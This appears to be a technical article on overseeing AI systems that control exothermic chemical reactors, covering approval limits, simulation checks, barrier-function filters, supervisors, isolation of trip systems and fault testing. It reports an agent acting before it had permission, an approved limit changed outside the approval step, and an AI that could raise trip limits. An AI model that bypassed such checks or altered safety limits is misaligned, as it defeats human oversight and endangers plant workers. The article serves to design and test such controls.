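A laboratory can also approve a set of limits once and let an agent work within them. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested this at the University of Toronto with an agent that chose which of 28 small reaction mixtures to analyse next. A researcher first approved the goal, the measurement method, the permitted samples and the maximum number of injections into the instrument, then gave the agent permission to act in a separate step. The agent had no direct connection to the instrument, and software between them checked each request.

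The agent made 465 tool calls in the main part of the campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. In one case, the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had given permission, and then asked for permission. The others were mostly repeated requests and conflicts over the instrument. The agent once submitted 13 samples over almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher, so the limits had to work without step-by-step approval.

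The trial also revealed a way to bypass the checks. When the researcher decided to measure every sample, the limit had to rise from 20 injections to 30, but the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. The new limit was instead written directly into the campaign record, without going through the approval step. This change was harmless and followed the researcher's wishes, but a maximum feed rate stored in the same way could also be changed without approval.

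Liu and colleagues did not test the emergency stop during the campaign, and it does not interrupt an injection already under way. They also note that their checks are operational rather than chemical. Such checks can confirm that an agent has permission to set 50 °C and a nine-hour feed, but they cannot show whether the combination leaves 57 percent of the reactant unreacted.

### Simulation before execution

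A simulation can calculate the consequences of a combination like this before any material enters the reactor. *Safe-SDL* proposes a sequence modelled on database transactions. The AI system submits a request, and the software reserves the equipment and records its current state. A digital twin, which is a simulation kept in step with the real equipment, then calculates the whole path to the requested state. If every point on the path stays within the limits, the equipment carries out the request while the software compares the measurements with the prediction, and a large deviation stops the operation.

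In the catalyst case mentioned earlier, the AI planner first plans to inject all of the catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which keeps the simulation within the limits.

*Safe-SDL* calls this a "documented intervention" but presents it only as an illustrated timeline, without naming the reaction or giving quantities, reactor size or measured temperatures. The paper leaves empirical deployment results to future versions. The example is therefore best read as a schematic of how the check should work, not as evidence that the check has ever prevented a runaway.

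The example also needs to distinguish between adding a reactant and adding a catalyst. Slow addition limits accumulation when the added substance is a reactant that the reaction uses up. A catalyst is not used up in this way, so if the reactants are already in the vessel, they can release nearly all their heat however slowly the catalyst is added. The first few drops may keep the reaction going after the addition stops. The slow addition may look safe in the simulation while the cooling works, but if the cooling failed after five minutes, the mixture could still heat up by almost the full adiabatic rise.

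The simulation therefore has to include faults as well as normal operation. A simulation of the two-hour feed with working cooling shows a steady 80 °C and would pass. The MTSR of 140 °C appears only if the simulation assumes that the cooling fails at the end of the feed, when accumulation is highest. Similar runs should cover a stopped stirrer, a stuck feed valve and a wrong temperature reading.

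Even then, the simulation can be wrong if the reaction data are wrong. With the mistaken adiabatic rise of 60 K from the earlier example, the simulated temperature stays below 120 °C after the cooling fails, and the recipe passes. *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions for new reactions until experiments provide better data. Comparing the prediction with live measurements also helps, but the comparison has to include the heat removed by the jacket, because the vessel temperature would match the prediction until the cooling failed, even if the reaction data were wrong.

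*Safe-SDL* includes a rollback, similar to the way a database undoes a failed transaction. The rollback can restore an inventory record, but it cannot take the catalyst back out of the reactor. The simulation should therefore also check that an emergency action would still work at each stage of a recipe before approving it.

### A real-time filter

A filter checks each command while the reaction is running. The usual mathematical tool is a control barrier function, a function h of the reactor's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter lets h fall towards zero, but more and more slowly as it gets closer, so h never becomes negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the general condition, which for a state x and a command u is

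∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h) ≥ 0

Here f describes how the state changes by itself, g describes the effect of the command, and α is an increasing function that equals zero at h = 0. For a reactor with a temperature limit Tmax, the simplest choice is h = Tmax − T and α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. Since h falls exactly as fast as the temperature rises, the condition becomes

dT/dt ≤ γ(Tmax − T)

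With γ = 0.1 per minute and a limit of 120 °C, the mixture may warm by up to 4 °C a minute at 80 °C, but by only 1 °C a minute at 110 °C.

The temperature changes at the rate P − C, where P is the heating by the reaction and C the cooling by the jacket, both in degrees per minute. The filter therefore needs

C ≥ P − γ(Tmax − T)

If the AI system's command provides this much cooling, it passes unchanged. If not, the filter replaces it with the closest command that does. But the jacket has a maximum, Cmax, so a permitted command exists only as long as

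P − Cmax ≤ γ(Tmax − T)

Once the reaction's heating exceeds the maximum cooling by more than the right-hand side allows, no command is permitted. The table applies this to the two-hour feed. In each row, the cooling fails at the end of the feed and returns only when the mixture has reached the temperature in the first column.

| Temperature when the cooling returns | Heating by the reaction | Permitted temperature rise | Cooling required |
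|---|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 1.9 °C/min | 3.0 °C/min | None |
| 100 °C | 3.0 °C/min | 2.0 °C/min | 1.0 °C/min |
| 105 °C | 3.7 °C/min | 1.5 °C/min | 2.2 °C/min |
| 110 °C | 4.4 °C/min | 1.0 °C/min | 3.4 °C/min |

If the jacket can cool the mixture by at most 3 °C a minute, the filter has a permitted command up to about 108 °C and none at 110 °C. Closing the feed does not help because the feed has already ended. Without cooling, Cmax is zero and the filter has no permitted command above about 96 °C. Software that still uses the design value of 3 °C a minute would keep requesting cooling that the jacket cannot deliver.

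If γ were 0.5 per minute instead of 0.1, the filter would not require any cooling until about 111 °C, which leaves little time for the jacket to respond. Writing down a barrier is therefore much easier than finding one that works with real equipment. The 2026 paper *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* likewise identifies the main challenge as finding a barrier that remains valid when the available commands are limited.

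An optimiser is also likely to trigger the filter often. *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (Zhou and Matias, 2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the fastest batch never spends time below its temperature limit while the cooling is on. An AI system that aims for short batches would therefore tend to run at the limit, where any error in the filter matters most.

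### Adding accumulation to the filter

A filter based on temperature alone can pass a dangerous recipe. At the end of the nine-hour feed at 50 °C, the reaction heats the mixture by only 0.2 °C a minute, while the rule permits up to 7 °C a minute. Yet the unreacted material could heat the mixture to 136 °C.

Such a filter could even increase the danger. Zhou and Matias include the temperature of the incoming feed in their heat balance, and cold feed cools the mixture as it enters. Suppose the feed makes up a fifth of the finished batch and enters at 20 °C. It would cool a mixture at 80 °C by about 12 °C, then heat it by up to 150 °C when it reacts. If the jacket cannot remove heat fast enough, a filter based only on the current temperature might open the feed valve further to cool the mixture.

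The state therefore has to include accumulation. By the MTSR formula, a mixture at temperature T can reach T + A if the cooling fails, where A = X × ΔTad. A better barrier is

h = Tmax − (T + A)

The reaction raises T and lowers A by the same amount, so it has no effect on their sum. If the calculation ignores the small cooling effect of the feed, the sum changes only through feeding and cooling:

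d(T + A)/dt = F − C

F is the rate at which new reactant adds to A. The rule for the filter is then

F ≤ C + γ(Tmax − T − A)

Closing the feed makes F zero, which satisfies this rule everywhere inside the limit, even without cooling. Unlike the temperature-only filter, this rule therefore guarantees that a permitted command always exists, provided that the feed valve closes and nothing else heats the vessel.

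In the two-hour example, the requested feed adds 1.25 °C a minute to A. With γ at 0.1 per minute, the filter begins to slow the feed after about 37 minutes and eventually holds it at 59 percent of the requested rate. The whole feed takes about 2 hours and 50 minutes, and accumulation stays below 27 percent. A real plant would use a limit below 120 °C to leave room for error.

The Bhopal disaster of 1984 is another reason to treat temperature and concentration together. *Oscillatory thermal instability and the Bhopal disaster* (2010) examines the reaction of methyl isocyanate with water. On a heat-balance diagram like the one described at the beginning, the mixture appears safe from runaway even in surroundings at 19 °C. Calculating how concentration and temperature change together gives a catastrophic runaway under the same conditions.

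Because no ordinary sensor measures A, the filter needs an observer, an algorithm that calculates unmeasured quantities from measured ones. *Functional Observers with Linear Error Dynamics for Nonlinear Systems* (2021) applies one to a stirred-tank reactor in which the temperature and the total concentration of two hazardous reactants need monitoring. But any error in the estimate carries over to the filter. With the mistaken figure of 60 K for the adiabatic rise, the filter would never slow the two-hour feed.

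### A supervisor with a simple backup

A filter corrects the AI system's commands but leaves it in control. The Simplex architecture, a control software design from the 1990s, can take control away completely. It pairs an advanced controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A supervisor switches to the simple controller before the equipment reaches a state from which that controller cannot recover it. The safety argument does not depend on the advanced controller's behaviour, so engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the switching rule.

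On a semi-batch reactor, the backup might close the feed, open the cooling fully and keep the stirrer running. Deciding when to switch to it is harder. In the two-hour example, the supervisor has to switch within the first 48 minutes of the feed, while closing the valve is still enough. A rule based on a temperature of 90 °C might switch only after the feed has ended, too late for closing the valve to help.

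The best results come from systems with an obvious safe state. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a monitor that lets a learned controller act only if the system can still reach a known safe state afterwards. The controller committed no safety violations in simulated driving tasks, where the safe state was a stationary car. A reactor full of unreacted material has no equivalent of braking to a stop. A second version of the monitor, which used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, substantially reduced violations but did not guarantee safety.

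The supervisor also needs a rule for handing control back to the AI system. If it returns control as soon as the temperature drops, the AI system may resume feeding a mixture that is now too cold to react, as the operators did at Hartlepool. Requiring low accumulation and a normal reaction temperature before the handover would prevent this.

### Reinforcement learning on simulated reactors

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by having it try actions and scoring the results. Safe reinforcement learning adds penalties, constraints or filters to keep the controller away from dangerous conditions during training or afterwards. Researchers have applied it to several reactors, but the results below come from simulations.

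*Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, a 2025 paper, simulates a reactor with the same chemicals as the T2 accident, but in a continuous 4,000-litre tank instead of a batch reactor. The temperature limit is 480 K (207 °C). With a standard learning algorithm, the reactor exceeded the limit once in one training run of 50 episodes and nine times in another. With the paper's new method, it stayed within the limit for all 50 episodes. The method starts from a conventional optimal controller for a simplified reactor model, makes small changes and skips random exploration.

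Most of the benefit came from this starting point. The new controller's average score for deviations from the target, where lower is better, was 94 before training and 92 after. The two standard controllers scored 664 and 604 after training. However, the Chemical Safety Board's tests found that the dangerous second reaction began at about 199 °C, so a controller could stay within the 207 °C limit and still operate where that reaction starts. The task was also limited to bringing the reactor to a steady state, so the result provides little evidence about a cooling failure.

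Training a controller on a plant's historical data avoids dangerous experiments, but the data contain few examples of unusual conditions. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) simulated a polymerisation reactor that operates at 350 to 355 K (77 to 82 °C) and runs away at about 365 K. They trained a controller on data generated by conventional controllers, then added a neural network that adjusts the trained controller's actions. The combination kept the reactor stable in all three scenarios (a start-up and two product changes) and could outperform conventional control.

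The correction network estimates how far an action will leave the reactor from its target temperature and polymer concentration, not how close the reactor is to a runaway. The controller also receives no measurement of the initiator or of the radicals that drive the reaction, so it cannot directly distinguish two mixtures with the same temperature and polymer content but different amounts of initiator. It acts only every 30 minutes, so it could entirely miss a runaway as fast as the one in the two-hour feed example.

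Other methods leave more of the work to conventional control. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with iterative learning control, which improves control from one batch to the next, and tests the combination on an exothermic batch reaction with a permitted temperature range. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control of Chemical Processes* (2025), the learned part chooses 14 recipe settings and ordinary controllers regulate the temperature. The method also constrains the adiabatic temperature, which the mixture could reach without cooling, so the controller must account for accumulated reactant.

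"Safe" often has a statistical meaning in this field. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that the standard framework limits the expected penalty for violations over many episodes and does not prohibit individual ones. Suppose a temperature violation carries a penalty of 1,000 points and the permitted average is 1 point per batch. A controller that exceeds the temperature limit in one batch out of a thousand would meet the requirement. This may be acceptable for product quality, but a single temperature violation could destroy a reactor.

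### Keeping the safety system out of reach

None of these checks can replace a separate safety instrumented system. Review and simulation are already over when a coolant pump fails mid-batch. A filter or supervisor is still running, but it normally shares sensors, valves and power with the control system, so the fault that causes the emergency may also disable it. Filters and supervisors also depend on a calculated state, while a simple trip compares a measurement with a fixed limit. The trip can act whether the emergency is caused by an AI system's command, an operator's mistake or a blocked pipe.

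The trip keeps this independence only if the AI system has no write access to it. The system must be unable to change the trip limits, logic, bypasses, sensor calibration or reset, either directly or through an indirect route such as an engineering computer that can reprogram the safety controller. An AI agent could misuse such access without any harmful intent, because raising the limit is an easy way to reduce false trips if someone asks it to. The Toronto campaign record shows how readily a number stored in ordinary software can change outside the approval process.

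An AI system may need to receive a signal that a trip has occurred so that it stops sending commands that conflict with the emergency response. A one-way link can send this signal out of the safety system without letting anything back in. When a recipe needs a new limit, an authorised person can enter it at the safety controller after a separate review. A physical key switch can block changes at all other times.

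Deliberate attacks are another reason for isolation. *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2020) uses a reactor as its example and notes that many protections depend on control and safety systems that a cyber attack could compromise. The Triton malware, discovered in 2017, targeted safety controllers at an industrial plant and showed that attackers can compromise them over a network. Connecting an AI system to the safety controller would give attackers one more route to it.

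Isolation protects the trip limit from change, but the limit may still be wrong for a new recipe. Even a perfectly isolated trip at 90 °C acts too late for the two-hour feed. The plant must therefore restrict the AI system to the range of recipes for which the engineers designed the trip. Some of these restrictions can be physical. The orifice plates at Hartlepool, for example, limit the feed regardless of the rate set in the software, and changing that limit requires someone to replace the plates by hand.

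## Testing an emergency response without causing the emergency

A plant can't test its emergency response by letting a full reactor run away. Snee and Cusco rule out full-scale runaway trials of inhibitor systems as too hazardous, and note that companies install these systems without testing them that way. Engineers instead test the parts separately and argue from the results that the whole response would work. For the water quench in the earlier time budget, they would measure the heat release in a calorimeter and use a simulation to calculate the deadline of 540 seconds. They would time the delivery in a trial with plain water, and time the sensor, logic and valve in a test of the trip. The argument fails if the test conditions don't match those of the emergency. For example, a water trial in a half-full vessel with the stirrer running is poor evidence about a full vessel in which the stirrer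 has stopped.

### Calorimetry

A reaction calorimeter runs the intended recipe in a small stirred vessel and measures the heat flowing into the vessel's jacket. It shows how much heat the reaction releases and how much reactant has accumulated at each point of the feed, but only while the cooling works. An adiabatic calorimeter reproduces the runaway by keeping the surroundings as hot as the sample, so almost no heat escapes. Berdouzi, Villemur and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Simulation for Risk Analysis*, used one to study the reaction of sodium thiosulphate with hydrogen peroxide. When they injected all the peroxide at once, the mixture heated up from 62.5 to 150.2 °C.

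The two instruments can lead to different conclusions about how a reaction behaves. Snee, Barcons and colleagues (1992), in *Characterisation of an exothermic reaction using adiabatic and isothermal calorimetry*, studied an esterification that looked simple in adiabatic tests but turned out to be autocatalytic when measured at constant temperature. In an adiabatic run, the temperature and the amount of product rise together, so it is hard to tell which is speeding up the reaction.

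The sample container is another source of error, because it absorbs some of the heat. Engineers correct for this with the phi factor:

φ = (heat capacity of sample + heat capacity of container) / heat capacity of sample

A full-size reactor has a phi factor close to 1. Wilcock and Rogers, in *Characterisation of Runaway Reactions and Use of Data in Simulation Programs*, give an example of a container with a phi factor of 1.38. In that container, the 150 K adiabatic rise of the earlier semi-batch example would appear as 109 K. An engineer who forgot to correct for this would conclude that a feed cutoff can tolerate 37 percent accumulation instead of 27 percent. In a simulator using the same uncorrected figure, a feed of about 2.2 hours would pass, although its true MTSR is 135 °C.

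Even the corrected figure can be too low, because the correction ignores the heat that evaporates the sample. *Beyond Phi Factor* (Zhao, 2014) describes a case in which the measured reaction heat was 7 percent too low in a container 60 percent full.

A simulator also needs an equation for the reaction rate, and a good fit to one experiment does not show that the equation is right. Wilcock and Rogers fitted a simple first-order model to a runaway of methanol and acetic anhydride that started at 28.8 °C. The model reproduced the 79-minute reaction time to within about a minute, but it was off by more than four minutes for a second run starting at 23.5 °C. That error would hardly matter in practice, but it showed that the model had the wrong mechanism. An autocatalytic model matched both runs to within about a minute. They recommend testing at least two starting temperatures and using the model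 fitted to the first run to predict the second.

In the same paper, changing the activation energy by 8 to 10 percent, with everything else fixed, cut the predicted time to runaway from 24 hours to two. The error is usually smaller when all the constants come from one experiment, because mistakes in the activation energy and the other rate constant largely cancel out. In the paper's example, the predictions then differed by only 20 minutes. The errors no longer cancel if the two constants come from different publications, and a language model assembling data for a new recipe could easily combine them that way.

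Calorimetry samples may also be cleaner than the materials in the plant. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, can pick up iron from pipes. Berdouzi and colleagues cite a figure that 20 milligrams of iron per kilogram makes the peroxide decompose about 33,000 times faster. A test with fresh laboratory peroxide would miss this effect. A well-stirred sample of a few grams also doesn't show what happens when several tonnes mix badly.

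### Dynamic simulation

A dynamic simulation combines the calorimetry data with the vessel, valves and controllers, and calculates how a fault develops over time. Berdouzi and colleagues simulated their reaction at 60 °C in a 100-litre semi-batch reactor. They first identified 24 deviations in a hazard and operability study, then simulated those whose outcome was uncertain.

| Simulated fault | Highest temperature rise |
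|---|---|
| Total loss of cooling when the feed starts | 61 °C |
| The same, with a trip that closes the feed at 70 °C | 22 °C |
| Undiluted peroxide | 3 °C |
| Peroxide contaminated with iron | 1 °C |
| Undiluted peroxide contaminated with iron | 59 °C |

The trip acted after the temperature had risen by 10 °C, and the peroxide already in the vessel then raised it by another 12 °C. Undiluted peroxide and iron contamination were each almost harmless while the cooling worked, but together they caused the first 10 °C rise in less than four minutes. The reactor would have passed tests that introduced each fault separately.

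In another simulation, an operator set the temperature to 6 °C by mistake, which more than doubled the peak accumulation of peroxide. Returning to 60 °C after the feed caused an overshoot of only 7.6 °C, so this case ranked as low risk. But the cooling worked throughout, and Berdouzi and colleagues did not include the harder test of a cooling failure during the reheating.

In a master's thesis at the University of Tennessee, *Application of calorimetric testing and dynamic simulation*, McNabb (2000) used the approach to assess emergency shutdown, quench and dump systems for a simple distillation in which a complex runaway reaction could occur. McNabb measured the heats and rates of reaction in an adiabatic calorimeter, built a simulation of the distillation from these measurements, and used it to model a loss of cooling, a loss of vacuum and excess heating.

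A typical emergency shutdown kept the vessel below its pressure limit in two of the three cases. It was ineffective on its own after a loss of vacuum, probably because the boiling point rises, so the liquid stops boiling and loses that cooling while the reaction continues. Starting the shutdown at a lower temperature and adding a system to dump the contents significantly reduced the danger.

The shutdown system would have passed a study that simulated only the loss of cooling. But McNabb's results depend on the calorimetry and on the simulated equipment working as designed. They cannot show whether a real dump valve would open or whether the outlet would be clear.

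### Small-scale quench trials

Small runaways can test a quench or an inhibitor on the actual chemistry. The British programme behind Snee and Cusco's paper worked up from calorimeters to a one-litre reactor and then to 170 kg of styrene in a 340-litre vessel, with a control room 100 metres away. *Reaction inhibition in the control of exothermic runaway* (Middle, Bussey and colleagues, 2005) describes a calorimeter test in which the inhibitor stopped the temperature rise at once. The temperature began to climb again about an hour later, so a half-hour trial would have counted as a success. After three hours the runaway had resumed almost as vigorously as without the inhibitor. More inhibitor lengthened the delay but hardly changed the final temperature.

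In the 340-litre vessel, the inhibitor stopped all three runaways, and the temperature never rose more than 3 °C above its value at injection. In the third run, the stirrer stopped just before the injection. The inhibitor had failed after the same fault in the one-litre reactor, and a simulation of mixing in the larger vessel predicted that the runaway would continue. The simulation underestimated the force of the incoming jet, which did much of the mixing. The liquid also kept circulating for about ten seconds after the stirrer stopped, and the injection took place at 120 °C, compared with 130 °C in the failed one-litre test.

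The simulator's error was on the safe side here, but it may not be elsewhere. *CFD simulation of shortstopping runaway reactions* (2006) compared impellers with a single jet and found the jet ineffective, even with extra inhibitor. Whether a jet is enough seems to depend on the vessel and injection system. Rowe's 36-cubic-metre reactor has about a hundred times the volume of the pilot vessel, so a designer should not assume that a jet would mix its contents equally well.

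### Full-scale trials with harmless liquids

Operators can answer some of the questions about size with water trials in the production vessel. They can fill the vessel to its working level, discharge the quench tank into it, and see how long delivery takes and whether the vessel overflows. They can also heat the water and measure how fast the jacket actually cools it. Snee and Cusco used this method with hot inert liquids to measure heat transfer in their pilot vessel.

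In *An experimental and CFD study of liquid jet injection*, Torré, Fletcher and colleagues (2008) made mixing visible by injecting about half a litre of fluorescent dye into a transparent, water-filled pilot vessel 45 centimetres wide and filming it under ultraviolet light. The jet's paths agreed very well with their flow model. Engineers can use such a model to compare injection points, though agreement in a pilot vessel does not validate it for a much larger one.

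A trial with water does not reproduce the self-heating and frothing of a runaway reaction or the thickening of a polymer. In the styrene trials, Middle and colleagues report a heat-transfer coefficient of 190 W/(m² K) at full stirring speed and 60 W/(m² K) with the stirrer stopped. Snee and Cusco's simulation used a single value and overestimated the cooling, partly because it ignored the thickening of the mixture. A coefficient measured in water would probably be too high for the same reason.

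### Testing the trip itself

Technicians can test the trip thoroughly without any chemicals. In a logic test, a technician disconnects the temperature sensor and injects a signal equivalent to 90 °C. This shows whether the safety logic trips at the right value and sends the command to close the feed valve. It doesn't test the valve itself or the sensor, which may have a thick deposit on its thermowell.

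A partial stroke test, which moves the valve perhaps a tenth of its travel, can take place during production and shows that the valve has not seized. Confirming that the valve closes fully in time requires a full stroke, and confirming that it seals requires a flow or leak measurement.

In an end-to-end proof test, a technician heats the real probe in a bath until the trip acts, then checks that the valve closes within its permitted time and that the feed stops. The test should also confirm that the valve stays closed when the probe cools, and that nobody has left a bypass on after the test. The longer a plant waits between proof tests, the more likely a hidden fault is to be present when the trip is needed.

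An end-to-end test can miss a fault in a redundant sensor. If one sensor in a two-out-of-three arrangement is dead and a technician heats all three, the other two still cause the trip and the test appears to succeed. Green (2016), in *Proof Testing*, distinguishes a functional test, which may pass in this way, from a proof test, which checks every element and should reveal every fault. Here, a proof test means checking each sensor separately and checking that each pair can cause a trip.

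The Health and Safety Executive's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* lists other reasons why tests miss faults. Testing would destroy some components, and others are inaccessible during production or would expose workers to pressure or toxic material if tested. Some kinds of failure have no direct test. Testing a rupture disc destroys it, so the plant has to rely on inspection, replacement and the manufacturer's tests of similar discs. The tester's skill also matters. The five-stage method for writing proof-test procedures described by Bell, a functional safety consultant, includes competence requirements for the people responsible.

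None of these tests would reveal that the trip limit is wrong for the recipe, as it was for the two-hour feed.

### Testing a range of recipes

For a fixed recipe, engineers can run one set of calorimetry experiments and simulate the faults around it. If an AI system chooses the recipe, the tests must cover the full range it may choose from. Suppose the AI system in the semi-batch example can set any temperature from 75 to 85 °C and any feed time from four to nine hours. The original recipe is 80 °C and nine hours, with an MTSR of 95 °C. Shortening the feed to four hours raises the MTSR to 113 °C, and lowering the temperature to 75 °C raises it to 96 °C. Either change alone keeps the MTSR below the 120 °C at which the mixture decomposes quickly, but making both raises it to 121 °C.

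Tests that vary one setting at a time can approve a range that contains a dangerous recipe. Engineers should first test the corners of the range, using calorimetry on the actual mixture at each one. They can use a simulator between the corners if it correctly predicts the results of experiments not used to build it. Choices such as solvent, catalyst or supplier have no intermediate values, so each option needs its own measurements.

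### Searching for what beats the cutoff

A simulator can run thousands of combinations of settings, faults and timings, but far more are possible. Scenario search uses an algorithm to look for the combinations that end in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a version in which a reinforcement learning adversary chooses disturbances, such as a sensor error or a loss of coolant, at each step of a simulation. The adversary earns a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the disturbances are likely. The search returns the most likely path to failure that it found.

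The method treats the system under test as a black box, which suits AI systems and commercial control software. Researchers first used it on a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. For a reactor, the black box would contain the AI system, the control system and the trip, and the adversary would control the faults.

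For this purpose, the reward needs to change so that the adversary can choose any permitted recipe without losing reward. Favouring likely faults makes sense because faults happen by chance, but an optimiser chooses recipes for a reason and may repeatedly return to recipes that a random choice would rarely pick.

A search can easily do better than a person at choosing when the cooling should fail in a test. The earlier calculations assumed that the cooling fails at the end of the feed. A slightly earlier failure is worse, because the feed continues until the mixture reaches the trip limit. With a 3.3-hour feed at 80 °C, a failure ten minutes before the end lets the mixture reach 90 °C just as the feed finishes, so the trip comes too late to keep any reactant out. The mixture can then reach 127 °C instead of 120 °C. The 3.3-hour minimum calculated earlier is therefore long enough only if the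 feed closes as soon as the cooling fails, for example by tripping on low coolant flow.

Detailed simulations are slow, so Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for failures in a faster, less detailed simulator first and then adapt them to the detailed one. In their case studies, this took significantly fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching it directly. For a reactor, the simpler simulator could be the heat balance used in these examples. The heat balance doesn't model layers of unmixed reactant or froth in the vent line, so finding failures caused by them would require a separate search in the detailed simulator.

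*Adaptive Stress Testing* also compares two systems by having the adversary look for scenarios where the new system fails and the old one does not. A plant could use this to compare AI-chosen recipes with its established one. Finding no failure is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method generally cannot prove that no failure exists. A failure may lie outside the scenarios searched or depend on physics the simulator doesn't model.

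### Faults in real time

Several research groups already test AI systems by causing faults on purpose, a method called fault injection. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) provides a simulated stirred tank with an exothermic reaction. The AI system responds to a fault, such as a weakening outlet pump, by proposing new setpoints for temperature, level and inlet flow.

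*OperAItor* (2026) tests language-model agents on a simulated reactor and distillation column. In four of the scenarios, the condenser lost cooling, and no single action the researchers evaluated could keep the plant within its safe limits. A better model choosing among the same actions would not have helped, so these scenarios need an earlier response, a combination of actions or a separate protection.

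The simulated process in *OperAItor* paused while the agents and the software checking their actions worked, but a real reactor would have kept heating. Emergency jacket cooling had a 20-second margin in the earlier time budget, so waiting 30 seconds for an AI system's decision before cooling would use up that margin.

Hardware-in-the-loop trials include these delays. Engineers connect the real safety controller, control system and sometimes the valves to a computer that simulates the reactor in real time. The computer sends the signals real sensors would send, and the simulated reactor responds to the commands it receives. With the AI system connected, the trial can show whether it keeps requesting feed after a trip, overloads the network or reacts badly to a frozen reading. The heat release is still simulated, so errors in the chemistry model remain.

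### Testing on the simulator that trained the controller

These errors are most dangerous when the same simulator is used to train and test a controller. A controller trained with the mistaken adiabatic rise of 60 K would learn to treat short feeds as safe, and no test in that simulator would reveal the error. More training would only make the controller better at exploiting it.

The T2-inspired study, *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, trained and tested its controllers in simulation. If the temperature passed the limit, the training run ended immediately with a large penalty. This trains a controller to stay below the limit, but not to bring a reactor back from above it. Zero violations in such a test are evidence only about the simulated reactor.

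*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that differences between model and plant can make a learned controller perform below its best, and proposes continuing to train it on data from the real process. This may improve performance, but the plant's operators would have to repeat their tests afterward, as they would after retraining a detector.

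A better test uses a second simulator, built by a different team from separate calorimetry data. The team should vary uncertain values, such as reaction heat, activation energy and heat transfer, over the full range the measurements allow. Comparing both simulators with pilot runs the controller has never encountered can then show which is more accurate.

### A test matrix for one reactor

The matrix below applies these ideas to the semi-batch example, combining each of the four corners of the permitted range with each of four faults. The reaction data are unchanged, and the only trip closes the feed at 90 °C. The calculation ignores sensor delays and assumes each cooling failure happens at the worst moment. The first three fault columns give the highest temperature the mixture could reach without cooling, and a result above 120 °C counts as a failure. The last column gives the time available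 after the cooling failure for something else to stop the feed.

| Recipe | Cooling loss | Stirrer loss, with 30 more minutes of feed | Control thermometer 5 °C too high, then cooling loss | Cooling loss, with the feed valve stuck open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 °C, 4 hours | 130 °C | 138 °C | 141 °C | No time |
| 85 °C, 4 hours | 113 °C | 128 °C | 121 °C | 18 minutes |
| 75 °C, 9 hours | 106 °C | 105 °C | 112 °C | 86 minutes |
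| 85 °C, 9 hours | 100 °C | 104 °C | 103 °C | 88 minutes |

The cool, fast recipe fails every test. The hot, fast one passes when cooling is lost but fails when the stirrer stops, because the new reactant is assumed to collect without reacting, leaving no temperature rise to trigger the trip. The trade publication Lab Manager recommends an interlock that closes the feed as soon as stirring stops. With it, the hot, fast recipe could reach only about 109 °C.

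If the control thermometer drifts until it reads 5 °C too high, the control system keeps the mixture 5 °C too cold, so more reactant accumulates. This adds 3 to 11 °C to the result for a cooling loss. If the trip thermometer instead drifts until it reads 5 °C too low, the trip acts late, but that adds only 2 to 3 °C. An alarm that compares the two thermometers would reveal either fault.

Raising the minimum feed time to eight hours would keep every result in the first three columns at or below about 115 °C, but it would also give up most of the time the AI system could save. To allow faster feeds, the plant could add the stirrer interlock, a trip on low coolant flow and a second feed valve, then recalculate the matrix.

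The plant can test the equipment behind each column with water in both the vessel and the feed line, at the highest permitted feed rate. The time limits here are examples.

| Fault | What the testers do | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling loss | Shut the coolant valve and heat the trip probe in a bath | The feed stops within 10 seconds of the probe reaching 90 °C |
| Stirrer loss | Stop the stirrer during the feed, then restart it | The feed stops within 10 seconds and does not resume by itself |
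| Sensor drift | Add 5 °C to the control thermometer's signal | The comparison alarm sounds within a minute |
| Stuck valve | Hold the first feed valve open and trigger the trip | The second valve stops the feed within 10 seconds |

The plant should also run all 16 combinations as hardware-in-the-loop trials, with the AI system connected and free to send commands. It should then test pairs of faults, starting with those that share a cause, such as a power failure that stops both the stirrer and the coolant pump. If a combination fails, the plant has to add protection or remove that recipe from the AI system's permitted range. For each new version of the AI system, the plant has to repeat the hardware-in-the-loop trials but not the water trials.

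## How much evidence a reliability claim needs

A proof test shows that the cutoff worked on the day of the test. If the cooling fails eight months later, the feed valve may have seized by then. Engineers express this remaining doubt as the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safety function does not work when needed. The international standard IEC 61508 uses PFD to sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For functions needed more than once a year, it uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

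| Level | PFD, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

### From a failure rate to a PFD

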